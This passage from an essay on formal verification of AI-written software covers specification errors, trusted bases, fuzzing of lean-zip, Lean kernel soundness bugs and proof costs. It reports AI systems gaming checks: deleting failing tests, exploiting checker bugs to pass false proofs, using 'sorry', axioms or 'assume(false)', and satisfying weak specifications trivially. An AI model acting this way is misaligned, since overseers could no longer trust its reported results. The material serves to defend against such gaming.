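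**Deliberately broken implementations** let developers apply mutation testing to specifications. If a developer can still prove the broken program correct, the specification is too weak. A sorting function that returns an empty list would have exposed the weakness of the specification at the start of this section. *Spec-Harness* (2026) uses examples of buggy behaviour in a similar way, and tests preconditions and postconditions separately so that the developer can tell which to repair. Lahiri wants the deliberate faults to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. This is a good standard for code from honest authors, but a hostile author may introduce faults that don't resemble those mistakes.

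**Independent second versions** exposed most of the errors in CLEVER. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, each AI system wrote its own specification from the English description, without seeing the original, and then tried to prove the two equivalent. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 on its first run were as follows:

| Outcome of the comparison | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 59 |
| Claude found an error in the original | 66 |
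| Claude found an error in its own version | 9 |
| Claude found errors in both | 1 |
| Different but defensible readings of the English | 22 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

Most of the defensible differences were at the edges of the input range, such as values the English description didn't mention. Only the person who wants the software can settle these, so comparing two versions helps identify what to ask them.

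Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence than disagreement. A few flawed specifications passed the comparison because Claude had made the same mistake or used the same faulty definition. The test also counted two specifications as equivalent if every program that met one met the other, so two specifications that no program could meet would pass. Sosso and colleagues suggest preventing this by requiring a working program for each version.

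Amster and colleagues automate something close to expert reading. One AI model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement. For the function that should have removed the first element, the translation described a list without its last element, and the second model detected the difference. The first model doesn't see the requirement because a model given "remove the first element" tends to find that in the specification whether or not it is there.

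On Dafny specifications, this method flagged 94.5% of the defective ones and approved 91.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 100 of a company's 1,000 specifications were wrong, people would have to read about 170 flagged specifications, and about one in 150 of the rest would still be wrong. But the defective specifications came from deliberate small changes, and real errors may be harder to spot. Further tests, in which the second model also saw the specification, suggest that the strongest models gain almost nothing from the translation step.

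### How well AI systems write specifications

People could save more time if AI also wrote the specification. Several groups have measured how well AI does this, but their criteria differ too much for their figures to be directly comparable.

| Study | Task | Best result | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 189 Lean functions | 52.3% (o3) | Neither too weak nor too strong, by proof or tests against a reference |
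| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 competition problems in Verus | 77.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Passes every test, including adversarial ones |
| Sosso and colleagues | 80 Lean functions with sound references | 81.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Proved equivalent to the reference in at least one of up to three runs |

These results suggest progress since 2025, and AI companies have released stronger models since the two 2026 studies. Sosso and colleagues report a much higher figure, 98.8% of all 161 problems, if any defensible reading of the English counts as a success. That figure depends on the AI's own judgement, but the researchers inspected its arguments and found them reliable.

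Smaller open models do much worse, at least on system designs. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 models with public weights on 26 designs in TLA+, a language for describing systems such as databases and network protocols. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of runs produced a specification that passed TLA+'s model checker. None passed with the other three. The failures included missing modules and conflicting directories, so the figures partly measure how well the models handled the tools. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a system for evaluating Lean specifications, avoids this problem by recording missing files and timeouts separately from genuine errors.

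Writing a specification can be harder for an AI than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems with a single correct answer for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. This may be partly because models are trained on far more Python than Verus. But the tasks also differ, since a program needs only one way to reach an answer, while a specification must describe every valid input and every acceptable answer. Ye and colleagues found that giving models the correct code made little difference to their specifications and sometimes made them worse.

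An AI that checks its own specifications misses many errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex checked 191 of its own specifications that tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49 of them.

In about a quarter of the successful proofs inspected from the vericoding benchmark, the AI had proved something other than what the original author intended. Bursuc and colleagues had used AI to translate many of the benchmark's specifications from one language to another, and an AI judge to compare the translations with the originals. They then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Many of the weak specifications in Verus resulted from bad translation, whereas some in Lean had already been weak in the original sources.

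Some of the weak specifications had trivial solutions, and the AI systems found them. Bursuc and colleagues don't count this as cheating, because the code met the specification. A company that used such code would have a useless program even though its proof was valid.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematicians have recently accepted a proof that nobody has read in full. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. He published the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, declared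 both the statement and the proof correct a day after the announcement.

They could do this so quickly because the statement is short. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Mathlib already contained a version of the statement in Lean.

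IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the maintainers' joint statement, which explains how they made sure that the 17 million lines prove this version. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the theorem statement. The maintainers put it in a separate file that uses nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem matched it exactly, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have weakened it unnoticed.

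The statement relies on Mathlib's definitions, including that of the zeta function, and a mistake in one of them would have changed the statement's meaning. But people would probably have noticed a wrong definition when they tried to use it to prove familiar facts, such as that the function's value at 2 is π²/6. Software specifications often rely on definitions that were written for a single project and that few people have used. One of CLEVER's problems had a faulty definition of this kind, and comparing the two specifications didn't reveal the fault because both used the same definition.

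A more fundamental difference is that people run programs to get work done, but not mathematical proofs. If a theorem is stated correctly and its proof is valid, the theorem is true, however long or ugly the proof is. Two programs that meet the same specification can still differ in speed, in what information they reveal and in what else they do. A specification can therefore omit side effects, a problem that mathematical statements don't have.

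Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in the AI's proof, and that researchers are trying to turn it into shorter explanations. Software teams have the same problem when they need to change a program that nobody has read.

### Whether specifications are easier to judge than code

De Moura proposes that people concentrate on specifications and let AI write the implementations. This assumes that a specification is easier to judge than the code it describes. The Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme example that supports this. Ye and colleagues' collection is more typical, with a median length of nine lines for the code and four for the specification, but its longest specification has 62 lines and its longest program has 38.

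Another advantage of specifications is that people need to read them only once, as long as they stay the same, even if an AI rewrites the implementation many times to make it faster or to suit new hardware. But a line of formal logic usually takes longer to read than a line of ordinary code, and fewer programmers can read it.

These figures come from small functions with clear purposes. Ye et al. and Agarwal et al. both caution that their problems don't represent large software projects. The ratio may be worse for a payroll system, where most of the code is tax rules and exceptions that the specification would also have to contain.

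June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify the seL4 operating-system kernel, warn that verification can create a false sense of security. People tend to use a program cautiously when they know nobody has checked it. If they hear it has been proved correct, they may stop testing and monitoring it, even though the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If that specification is weak, they could be worse off than with human review and no proof.

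Half of CLEVER's specifications were arguably wrong even though people had written them for very small problems, which suggests that this danger is real. But the same audit shows that AI can help find such errors. Lahiri points out that a team can also look for them before anyone has written an implementation, by testing the specification on correct and incorrect results.

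## What a proof takes on trust

Even a valid proof of exactly the right specification applies to the program on somebody's computer only if everything in the trusted base works too. For most proved programs, the trusted base has six layers:

| Layer | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs. |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code means. |
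| Runtime (support code that manages memory and files for every program in a language) | It does what the language promises. |
| Neighbouring code without proofs | It meets the preconditions of the proved code. |
| Hardware | Each instruction has the effect that the processor's manual describes. |
| Model of the environment | Networks, disks and users behave only in ways the proof allows for. |

### How AI agents built lean-zip

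The compression library lean-zip has put several of these layers to the test. De Moura describes its origin in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a C library that countless programs use to compress data, into Lean. Claude had minimal human guidance and no special training in proofs. The work had four steps:

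1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved theorems about the code.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem states that, for every compression level and every input smaller than one gigabyte (2^30 bytes), decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. A do-nothing compressor would also satisfy this theorem, but it would almost certainly have failed zlib's tests.

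The size limit comes from the way the program was proved correct, not from compression itself. Lean allows free reasoning about a function only if the function is guaranteed to finish. One way to guarantee this is to give the function a counter, called *fuel*, that goes down at every step. Claude chose an input limit that made the proof work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit, but the current theorem doesn't cover a two-gigabyte file.

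### Fuzzing a proved program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, April 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip with another Claude agent. Gopinathan first deleted all the theorems, specifications and documentation, because the agent might give up early if it learned that the code had been verified. Gopinathan then gave the agent a weekend, a fuzzer and several tools that detect memory errors.

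The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the code that unpacks ZIP, gzip and tar files. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program, and none of the crashes came from a memory error in lean-zip's own code. The agent traced the crashes to two faults.

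Both faults involve the same number. A ZIP archive contains a directory that gives the compressed size of each file. The part of lean-zip that reads archives took this number and asked Lean's runtime to read that many bytes, without comparing it with the real size of the archive. An attacker can write any number there:

- **If the number is several exabytes** (billions of gigabytes), the runtime tries to reserve more memory than the computer has, and the program crashes. An archive of 156 bytes is enough to cause this. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the sizes first and rejects the file.
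- **If the number is 2^64 − 1,** the runtime reserves far too little memory. It adds 24 bytes for its own records to the number requested, but a 64-bit sum wraps round at 2^64, so the result is 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads the file into them, overwriting whatever lies next in memory.

The second fault resembles the midpoint bug, because the sum is correct for unlimited integers but wrong for the machine's fixed-size integers. The missing check on the stated size resembles Heartbleed. Neither fault contradicts the round-trip theorem, which covers compressing and decompressing data in memory but not archives.

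Nothing had been proved about the archive code. A proof that it never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have prevented both failures in lean-zip. But the faulty addition was in the runtime, which is written in C++, and it affected every version of Lean 4 until then. Any other Lean program that let an attacker choose the size of a read was also exposed.

It is easy to lose track of which code the proofs cover. Gopinathan first describes the stripped-down program as "purely the verified code" and only later explains that the archive code was never verified.

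The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence for the proofs than it may seem. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system for the result. The unproved archive code didn't corrupt memory by itself either. Fuzzers that look for crashes also would not have noticed the fault the theorem rules out, a decompressor returning the wrong data.

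### Older evidence from compilers and distributed systems

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code. Gopinathan recalls that they found bugs in CompCert's unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation stages.

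Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC hardware. The model put no limit on a number that the actual instruction stores in 16 bits, so the proved compiler could produce instructions that don't exist. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them. Lecture slides from 2018 by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey list the same two weak points, the parser and the hardware's behaviour, as assumptions behind a verified compiler.

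In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, programs in which several computers cooperate, for example to store copies of the same data. By reviewing and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which caused servers to crash or return wrong results to clients. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between proved and unproved code. The team then built a toolkit for testing these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

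Code review helped find these bugs, so it was still worthwhile after the proofs were finished, though mostly in a small part of each system. A company that proves the core of a program could direct its reviewers and fuzzers to the code around it.

### Hardware faults and other surprises

According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, the chief executive of Antithesis, objects that a proof can't protect a program from hardware faults or user errors. Suppose the loop that finds the largest element of a list has reached i = 5 when a stray particle flips the highest bit of i in memory. If i is a signed 32-bit integer, it becomes −2,147,483,643. The loop invariant requires i to be at least 1, but the program doesn't check this while it runs, because the proof showed that it always holds.

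Mistakes in a chip's design are more dangerous because an attacker may be able to trigger them at will. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) found that even combinations of detection methods miss serious design bugs, partly because a chip has so many interdependent modules. The researchers also wrote software that exploits one such bug from the hardware-security competition Hack@DAC.

These limits on what a proof can guarantee don't favour human review, because a reviewer also assumes that the processor works. Better defences are memory that corrects its own errors, a second computer that repeats the calculation, and tests that deliberately introduce faults into the finished system.

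Wilson's experience is more awkward for supporters of formal verification. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on it, and that the company's tests then found more flaws in the code. The article doesn't identify the flaws, so they may have been in the specification, in unproved code or in some other layer. Wilson has an interest in the story because he sells a testing product, but lean-zip and Fonseca's study make it plausible. In Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), he also said that some problems call for proof or exhaustive testing instead of his own methods.

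In the same interview he explained why hardware makes tests hard to repeat. Processors sacrifice predictable timing for speed, and changing one bit in the memory of a Linux computer makes its whole state different within tens of microseconds. Unpredictable timing is less of a problem for a proof, which can cover every order of events at once if its model includes every order the machine can produce.

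The model of the environment can be wrong even when the hardware works as designed. A proof that a database never loses a confirmed order may assume that a disk has stored the data once it reports doing so. Some disks report success while the data is still in temporary memory, so a power cut can erase the order even though the proof is valid. Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches formal methods, adds that designers who have to weaken such an assumption can't tell in advance whether a more sophisticated system could still provide the same guarantee.

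### Whether proved parts make a proved whole

De Moura wants to rebuild the most important software, from cryptography to databases, out of proved components. He argues that components proved against a shared specification can be combined safely, because their composition is "guaranteed correct by construction". He thinks the advantage of proof over testing grows with the size of the system.

In a discussion of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* on the forum Lobsters, a commenter said that one of the most common ways verified code fails in production is that two components each meet their own specification but together violate a property of the whole system.

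Hoare's rules support de Moura in the simplest case. If one piece of code guarantees a sorted list and the next requires one, the second can safely run after the first. Dafny can confirm this from the two specifications alone.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a phone with a call-forwarding program that has been proved to meet its specification, which is to pass every incoming call to the number the phone's owner has chosen. Ann forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Ann. Both programs work exactly as specified, and a call to either person is forwarded back and forth endlessly. People want every call to end at a person or a mailbox, but neither program's specification requires this.

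A proof about a routine running alone may also fail to hold when other code shares its data. Suppose a routine checks that an account holds enough money and then subtracts the withdrawal, and is proved never to overdraw the account. If two copies each withdraw 80 from an account that holds 100, both may check the balance before either subtracts, and the account ends at −60. The proof holds only if nothing else changes the balance between the check and the subtraction.

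A stronger specification could prevent both failures by requiring the forwarding program to reject a call it has already forwarded and the withdrawal routine to lock the account. Another commenter suggested that de Moura's "shared specification" might mean a specification of the whole system, in which case his claim is correct. But even after each component is proved to meet its own specification, someone still has to work out what the whole system must guarantee and prove that the components' specifications imply it.

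De Moura gives an example of this larger kind of proof. Veil's developers used their tool, which is built on Lean, to prove that servers following the Rabia protocol always agree with one another, however many there are. In the process, they found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia that two other tools had missed.

### Shortcuts that stand in for a proof

In the failures described so far, the proofs themselves were valid, but an AI under pressure to produce a proof may also submit something that only looks like one.

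The simplest shortcut in Lean is `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Another is to add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are harmless, but an author can add any others, including the theorem itself. Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's chat that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Two added axioms may each look reasonable but contradict each other, and then every statement becomes provable. Suppose the axioms imply both A and not-A. Because A is true, "A or B" is true for any statement B, such as "this program is correct" or "1 = 2". Because A is also false, B must be true.

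Dafny and Verus have a similar shortcut. A programmer can write `assume` followed by a statement, and the verifier treats the statement as true from then on. This is useful for postponing part of a proof. But after `assume(false)`, every verification condition has the form "if false, then ...", which is always true, so the verifier accepts whatever code comes next. Assuming that x is greater than itself has the same effect, so a search for `assume(false)` won't catch every case. A safe acceptance tool has to reject every unproved assumption that isn't on an approved list.

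Lean's reference manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group. The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | Finds gaps and `sorry` in the theorem itself | The imported files |
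| List of axioms | Finds `sorry` and added axioms in everything the theorem depends on | That nobody has bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | That the stored files are well formed and nobody has changed what the statement means |
| comparator, with a second checker | Isolates the AI's code and compares the theorem with a trusted copy | The trusted copy, the isolation and the checkers |

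The list of axioms shows whether a proof depends on a `sorry`, because Lean turns every `sorry` into an axiom with a recognisable name. The editor's check marks are less reliable, since they appear even if a file that the proof imports contains a `sorry`.

To use comparator, a person first writes the theorem in a file the AI can't edit and lists the axioms the proof may use. Lean files can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes them, so comparator builds the AI's proof in a *sandbox*, which limits what the code can do to the computer. It then exports the finished proof as plain data, checks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. Rute had asked for a comparison of this kind in May 2025. According to the tool's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, nobody had independently tested how well it withstands malicious input.

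Even a list of approved axioms can let a false one through. A similar tool, Axiom's *verify proof*, lets users approve a whole family of axioms by the pattern of their names. Its instructions advise against doing this with untrusted code, because an attacker can give a false axiom a matching name.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a fake proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean's editor still marked it with double check marks. The genuine Lean proof that Anthropic had announced is 13 million lines long.

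The fault was in a function that extracts part of a piece of text. The function should return nothing when asked for one byte at a position enormously far beyond the end of the text. Its logical definition in Lean does that, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and rely on the answer, which can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Trail of Bits calculated the same extract both ways and so proved in Lean that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

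The kernel was not at fault. A proof that uses compiled code in this way depends on an extra axiom, which appeared in the proof's list of axioms. Anyone who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

The same bug is harder to avoid in software. Suppose someone uses a function's logical definition to prove that a program never reveals more than one byte of a secret text. The proof can be valid and need no extra axiom, but the compiled program could still return the whole text, because the proof doesn't cover the compiled version. Proving the property for the machine code itself, as a recent project on the Signal messenger did, removes the assumption that the compiled program matches the definition.

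Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part about 90 minutes after the report, and the team accepted it within about three hours. Making the two versions agree took five days.

### Errors in the kernel

A *soundness bug* is an error that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. Proof assistants other than Lean have had these bugs too. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 helped researchers find seven in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many others have had them.

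In the summer of 2026, Lean had several bugs that could let it accept a false proof. Lean's release notes of July 22 describe one that Patrick Hulin discovered with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only by malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

A more serious bug became public three days later, in a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the supposed disproof, written with AI assistance, on July 25. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

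The Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs:

- **Lean's kernel** rewrites certain complicated data types in a simpler form before checking them. If a definition included an argument that it never used, the argument disappeared in the rewriting and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression hidden there could lead to a contradiction.
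- **Nanoda** did check the argument, but the older version failed to check a type name in one kind of expression.

The older version of Nanoda would wrongly accept the expression hidden from Lean's kernel. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the Nanoda report.

Ordinary code couldn't trigger Lean's bug, because Lean examines definitions before it passes them to the kernel. The exploit used a *metaprogram*, which runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes of July 28, the bug could also be exploited through comparator, despite its sandbox.

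Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. The Lean team had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The team then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's release notes of August 10 list a dozen changes, five of which fixed definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs could make comparator accept an invalid proof when it used only Lean's own kernel.

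### Whether a proof can be gamed

De Moura wrote that "a proof cannot be gamed", whereas an AI can learn to pass tests without solving the problem. This is right as a claim about logic, because a consistent logic has no valid proof of a false statement. But an AI in training or at work only has to produce a file that a checker accepts, and the Collatz file passed two checkers.

Wilson worries that strict checking makes this sort of behaviour more likely. In the interview, he said that older tools for generating programs from specifications acted like "evil genies" that met the specification and ignored what the user wanted. He thinks AI models are better because they learned from people being helpful, but that repeatedly rejecting their work pushes them back towards behaving like the older tools. He has seen Claude Code delete tests that it couldn't pass. He also suspects that an AI in a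 loop with a strict verifier would make a program's design steadily worse to get it accepted. He presents this as a plausible failure and has no measurements of it.

De Moura's answer to faulty checkers is to keep the kernel small, have several independent versions of it, and repair bugs quickly.

A small kernel has less room for bugs, and people or AI systems can examine all of it. SMT-based verifiers such as Dafny don't have this advantage, since users must trust a large solver and the program that translates code into formulas. Regehr argues in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* that such tools are, if anything, harder to debug than other software. His example is Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisation preserves the meaning of the code. If Alive2 misses a real error, nobody has a reason to investigate, just as when a specification is too weak.

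Independent checkers are very effective at catching proofs that are wrong by accident. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, only one bad proof in a million gets past both. Independent checkers help much less against an attacker, who can look for a bug in each one separately and exploit both in one file. Adding a second checker of similar quality roughly doubles the attacker's work instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

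Checkers may also be less independent than their number suggests. Lean's June 2026 presentation lists four kernels, including lean4lean, which is written in Lean. But lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. Similarly, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a variant of Nanoda that started as a copy of it. A team that wants two independent checks should choose checkers that were written separately and keep both up to date, since the current version of Nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof.

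Fixing a kernel bug in an hour doesn't correct any bad proofs the kernel accepted before anyone found the bug. But proofs have an advantage over both tests and human review, because anyone can rerun every stored proof through the repaired kernel, and a proof that relied on the bug will fail. The Lean developers also keep a collection of files that every checker should reject, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* adds the flaw behind the Collatz case to it.

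De Moura's claim is therefore too strong, but his comparison with testing still holds. An AI can cheat a visible test just by reading it, as with the FizzBuzz program that contained only three answers. If the statement is fixed in advance, an AI can cheat an up-to-date kernel and a separate checker only by exploiting undiscovered bugs in both, and once a bug is fixed, no later proof can exploit it. AI systems are getting better at finding such bugs, but so are the people who use AI to look for them first.

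None of these remedies would have helped lean-zip, whose proofs were valid. A second kernel checks the same theorems but does not check the runtime or the archive code. De Moura's longer-term plan is to prove parsers, compilers and runtimes correct as well, removing them from the trusted base one at a time. Until then, much of the new industry depends on the same few unproven components. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, all hope to verify software with Lean. An error in Lean's runtime could affect programs from all of them.

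## Whether AI can supply the proofs at an acceptable cost

The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, shows how much work verification took before AI. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C correct with about 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The work took about 20 person-years, the combined working time of everyone on the team. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives this as twenty years, which could be mistaken for elapsed time. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

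At that rate, one specialist proves a little under two lines of C per working day. The agents that translated Bun into Rust added about 92,000 lines a day, so proving the code as fast as they wrote it would have taken around 50,000 specialists. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, seL4's proof cost about $460 per line of C. Bun's port cost about 16 cents per line.

By Kleppmann's test, a proof is worth its price if it costs less than the bugs it prevents. Suppose a 200-line component has a 5% chance of containing a bug that would cost the company $10,000. The company can justify spending up to $500 on a proof that rules the bug out. At seL4's rate, $500 pays for proving about one line, and proving the whole component would cost $92,000. The price would have to fall by a factor of nearly 200 for the proof to be worth it.

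### What AI systems could prove in 2025

In the largest published test of vericoding, from September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. A typical task was to write a function that adds two numbers given as strings of binary digits, and to prove that the result, read as a number, is their sum. They gave nine off-the-shelf AI models five attempts at each task, or ten on a difficult set about arithmetic with very long numbers.

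| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The headline results in the last column somewhat overstate the models' ability, because nine models with five attempts each had up to 45 attempts at a task. The Lean figures exclude about 4,000 other tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8%.

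The differences between languages arise partly because the AI had to prove different things in each. Verus code uses fixed-size machine integers, so a Verus proof must show that nothing overflows, a step that Dafny's unlimited integers make unnecessary. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models had learned mostly from mathematical proofs rather than proofs about code. They also note that a person writing Lean sees what remains to be proved after every step, while the models saw it only five times per task.

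The models nearly always produced an implementation, but they failed mainly on the proofs. Adding a plain-English description of the task made no significant difference.

DafnyBench, an older test, gives some idea of how fast the models were improving. It consists of 782 Dafny programs whose proofs lack the hints that the verifier needs, and the AI has to supply them. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68%. By September 2025 the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, so the failure rate fell from 32% to 11% in just over a year. The 96% also reported for September 2025 is less comparable with the 2024 result, because it again counts any program that at least one of the nine models solved.

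### What the benchmark leaves out

Most of the tasks ask for a single function, and most solutions take fewer than 100 lines. One of the larger tasks asks for two operations on a *heap* (a structure that gives quick access to its smallest element) and a proof that removing the elements one by one produces a sorted list. But no task resembles a browser or a payroll system, and success became less likely as solutions got longer.

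Success on single functions is a poor guide to success on whole programs. If an AI has an 82% chance of proving each function correct and its failures are unrelated, it has only a 14% chance of proving all ten functions in a small program. In practice a company would let the AI try again, or ask it to rewrite the function it couldn't prove. Five attempts is also very few. Bursuc and colleagues mention that Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

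The benchmark also supplies every specification. A company that starts with a paragraph of English has to write the specification and check it, and neither the success rates nor the number of attempts accounts for this work.

The models in the benchmark are now more than a year old, and a single AI system has since solved more problems from one of its sources, CLEVER, than all nine models did. In 2025 the nine models together solved 13 of CLEVER's 161 Lean problems (8.1%). In the 2026 audit by Sosso and colleagues, the single system wrote an implementation and a valid proof for 34 of the 80 CLEVER problems with flawed specifications. The studies gave their models different tools and tasks, and a specification that is too weak is easier to satisfy, but the flaws probably don't explain the whole difference.

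### Larger proofs with AI help

Two projects from 2026 are closer to seL4 in size. Lean's June 2026 presentation describes how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use a piece of data after giving it away or while another part of the program is changing it. A proof about a borrow checker therefore covers every program the checker accepts. Sergey's proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with AI, four or five times as fast as the estimated five to six months without it.

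Claude repaired broken proofs, copied successful patterns to similar cases and handled the routine ones. Sergey still had to devise new strategies. Working out how to treat calls between functions took two days. When a person has to supply the ideas, that person's speed limits the project, however fast the AI is.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Tom's Hardware gives six years for the original proof, while *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives about three person-years. The agents had a finished proof to follow, so the result shows how quickly AI can translate a proof, which is easier than finding one. In Bun's similar move from Zig to Rust, the team had to rely on tests to find mistakes in the translation, whereas Lean's kernel rejects any proof step that doesn't follow.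 People need to compare only the definitions and the final theorems with the originals.

### The proof about Signal

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the largest example so far. Its system of AI agents, AlphaProof Code, had proved security properties of the code behind Signal, a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof covers two parts of the protocol:

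- **PQXDH** lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The recipient leaves the necessary information on a server in advance.
- **The Triple Ratchet** keeps changing the keys during a conversation.

Changing the keys limits the damage if someone steals one. Suppose an attacker copies the keys from Ann's phone on Tuesday. Monday's messages should stay secret, because nobody can calculate old keys from new ones. If the attacker has lost access to the phone, Thursday's messages should be secret too, because by then the two phones have mixed fresh random values into their keys. The specifications state both protections as theorems, along with others about secrecy and about whether people in a conversation are who they claim to be.

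Tom's Hardware and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe how the work proceeded:

1. People defined the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent, such as specification writers, proof workers and coordinators.
2. Agents wrote a model of the computer in Lean. It defines what each instruction of an AArch64 processor, the kind in most phones, does to registers and memory, and how Linux runs a program.
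3. People and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to prove that the protocol has the required properties, and 5.3 million to prove that the compiled instructions implement the protocol.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

The process took four weeks. If the agents wrote all 6.5 million lines in that time, they averaged more lines of proof per day than the seL4 team wrote altogether. Line count is a poor measure of work, though, because an AI doesn't need to keep a proof short. DeepMind's summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives the total as "over three million lines", about half the press figure. The summary may count only part of the proof. The press figure is more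 plausible because it comes with a breakdown.

The agents worked on the *binary*, the machine code that the compiler produces, instead of the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Working on the binary is much harder because one line of source code can become many instructions, and most of the names and structure that help a person follow a program are gone.

### How much of Signal the proof covers

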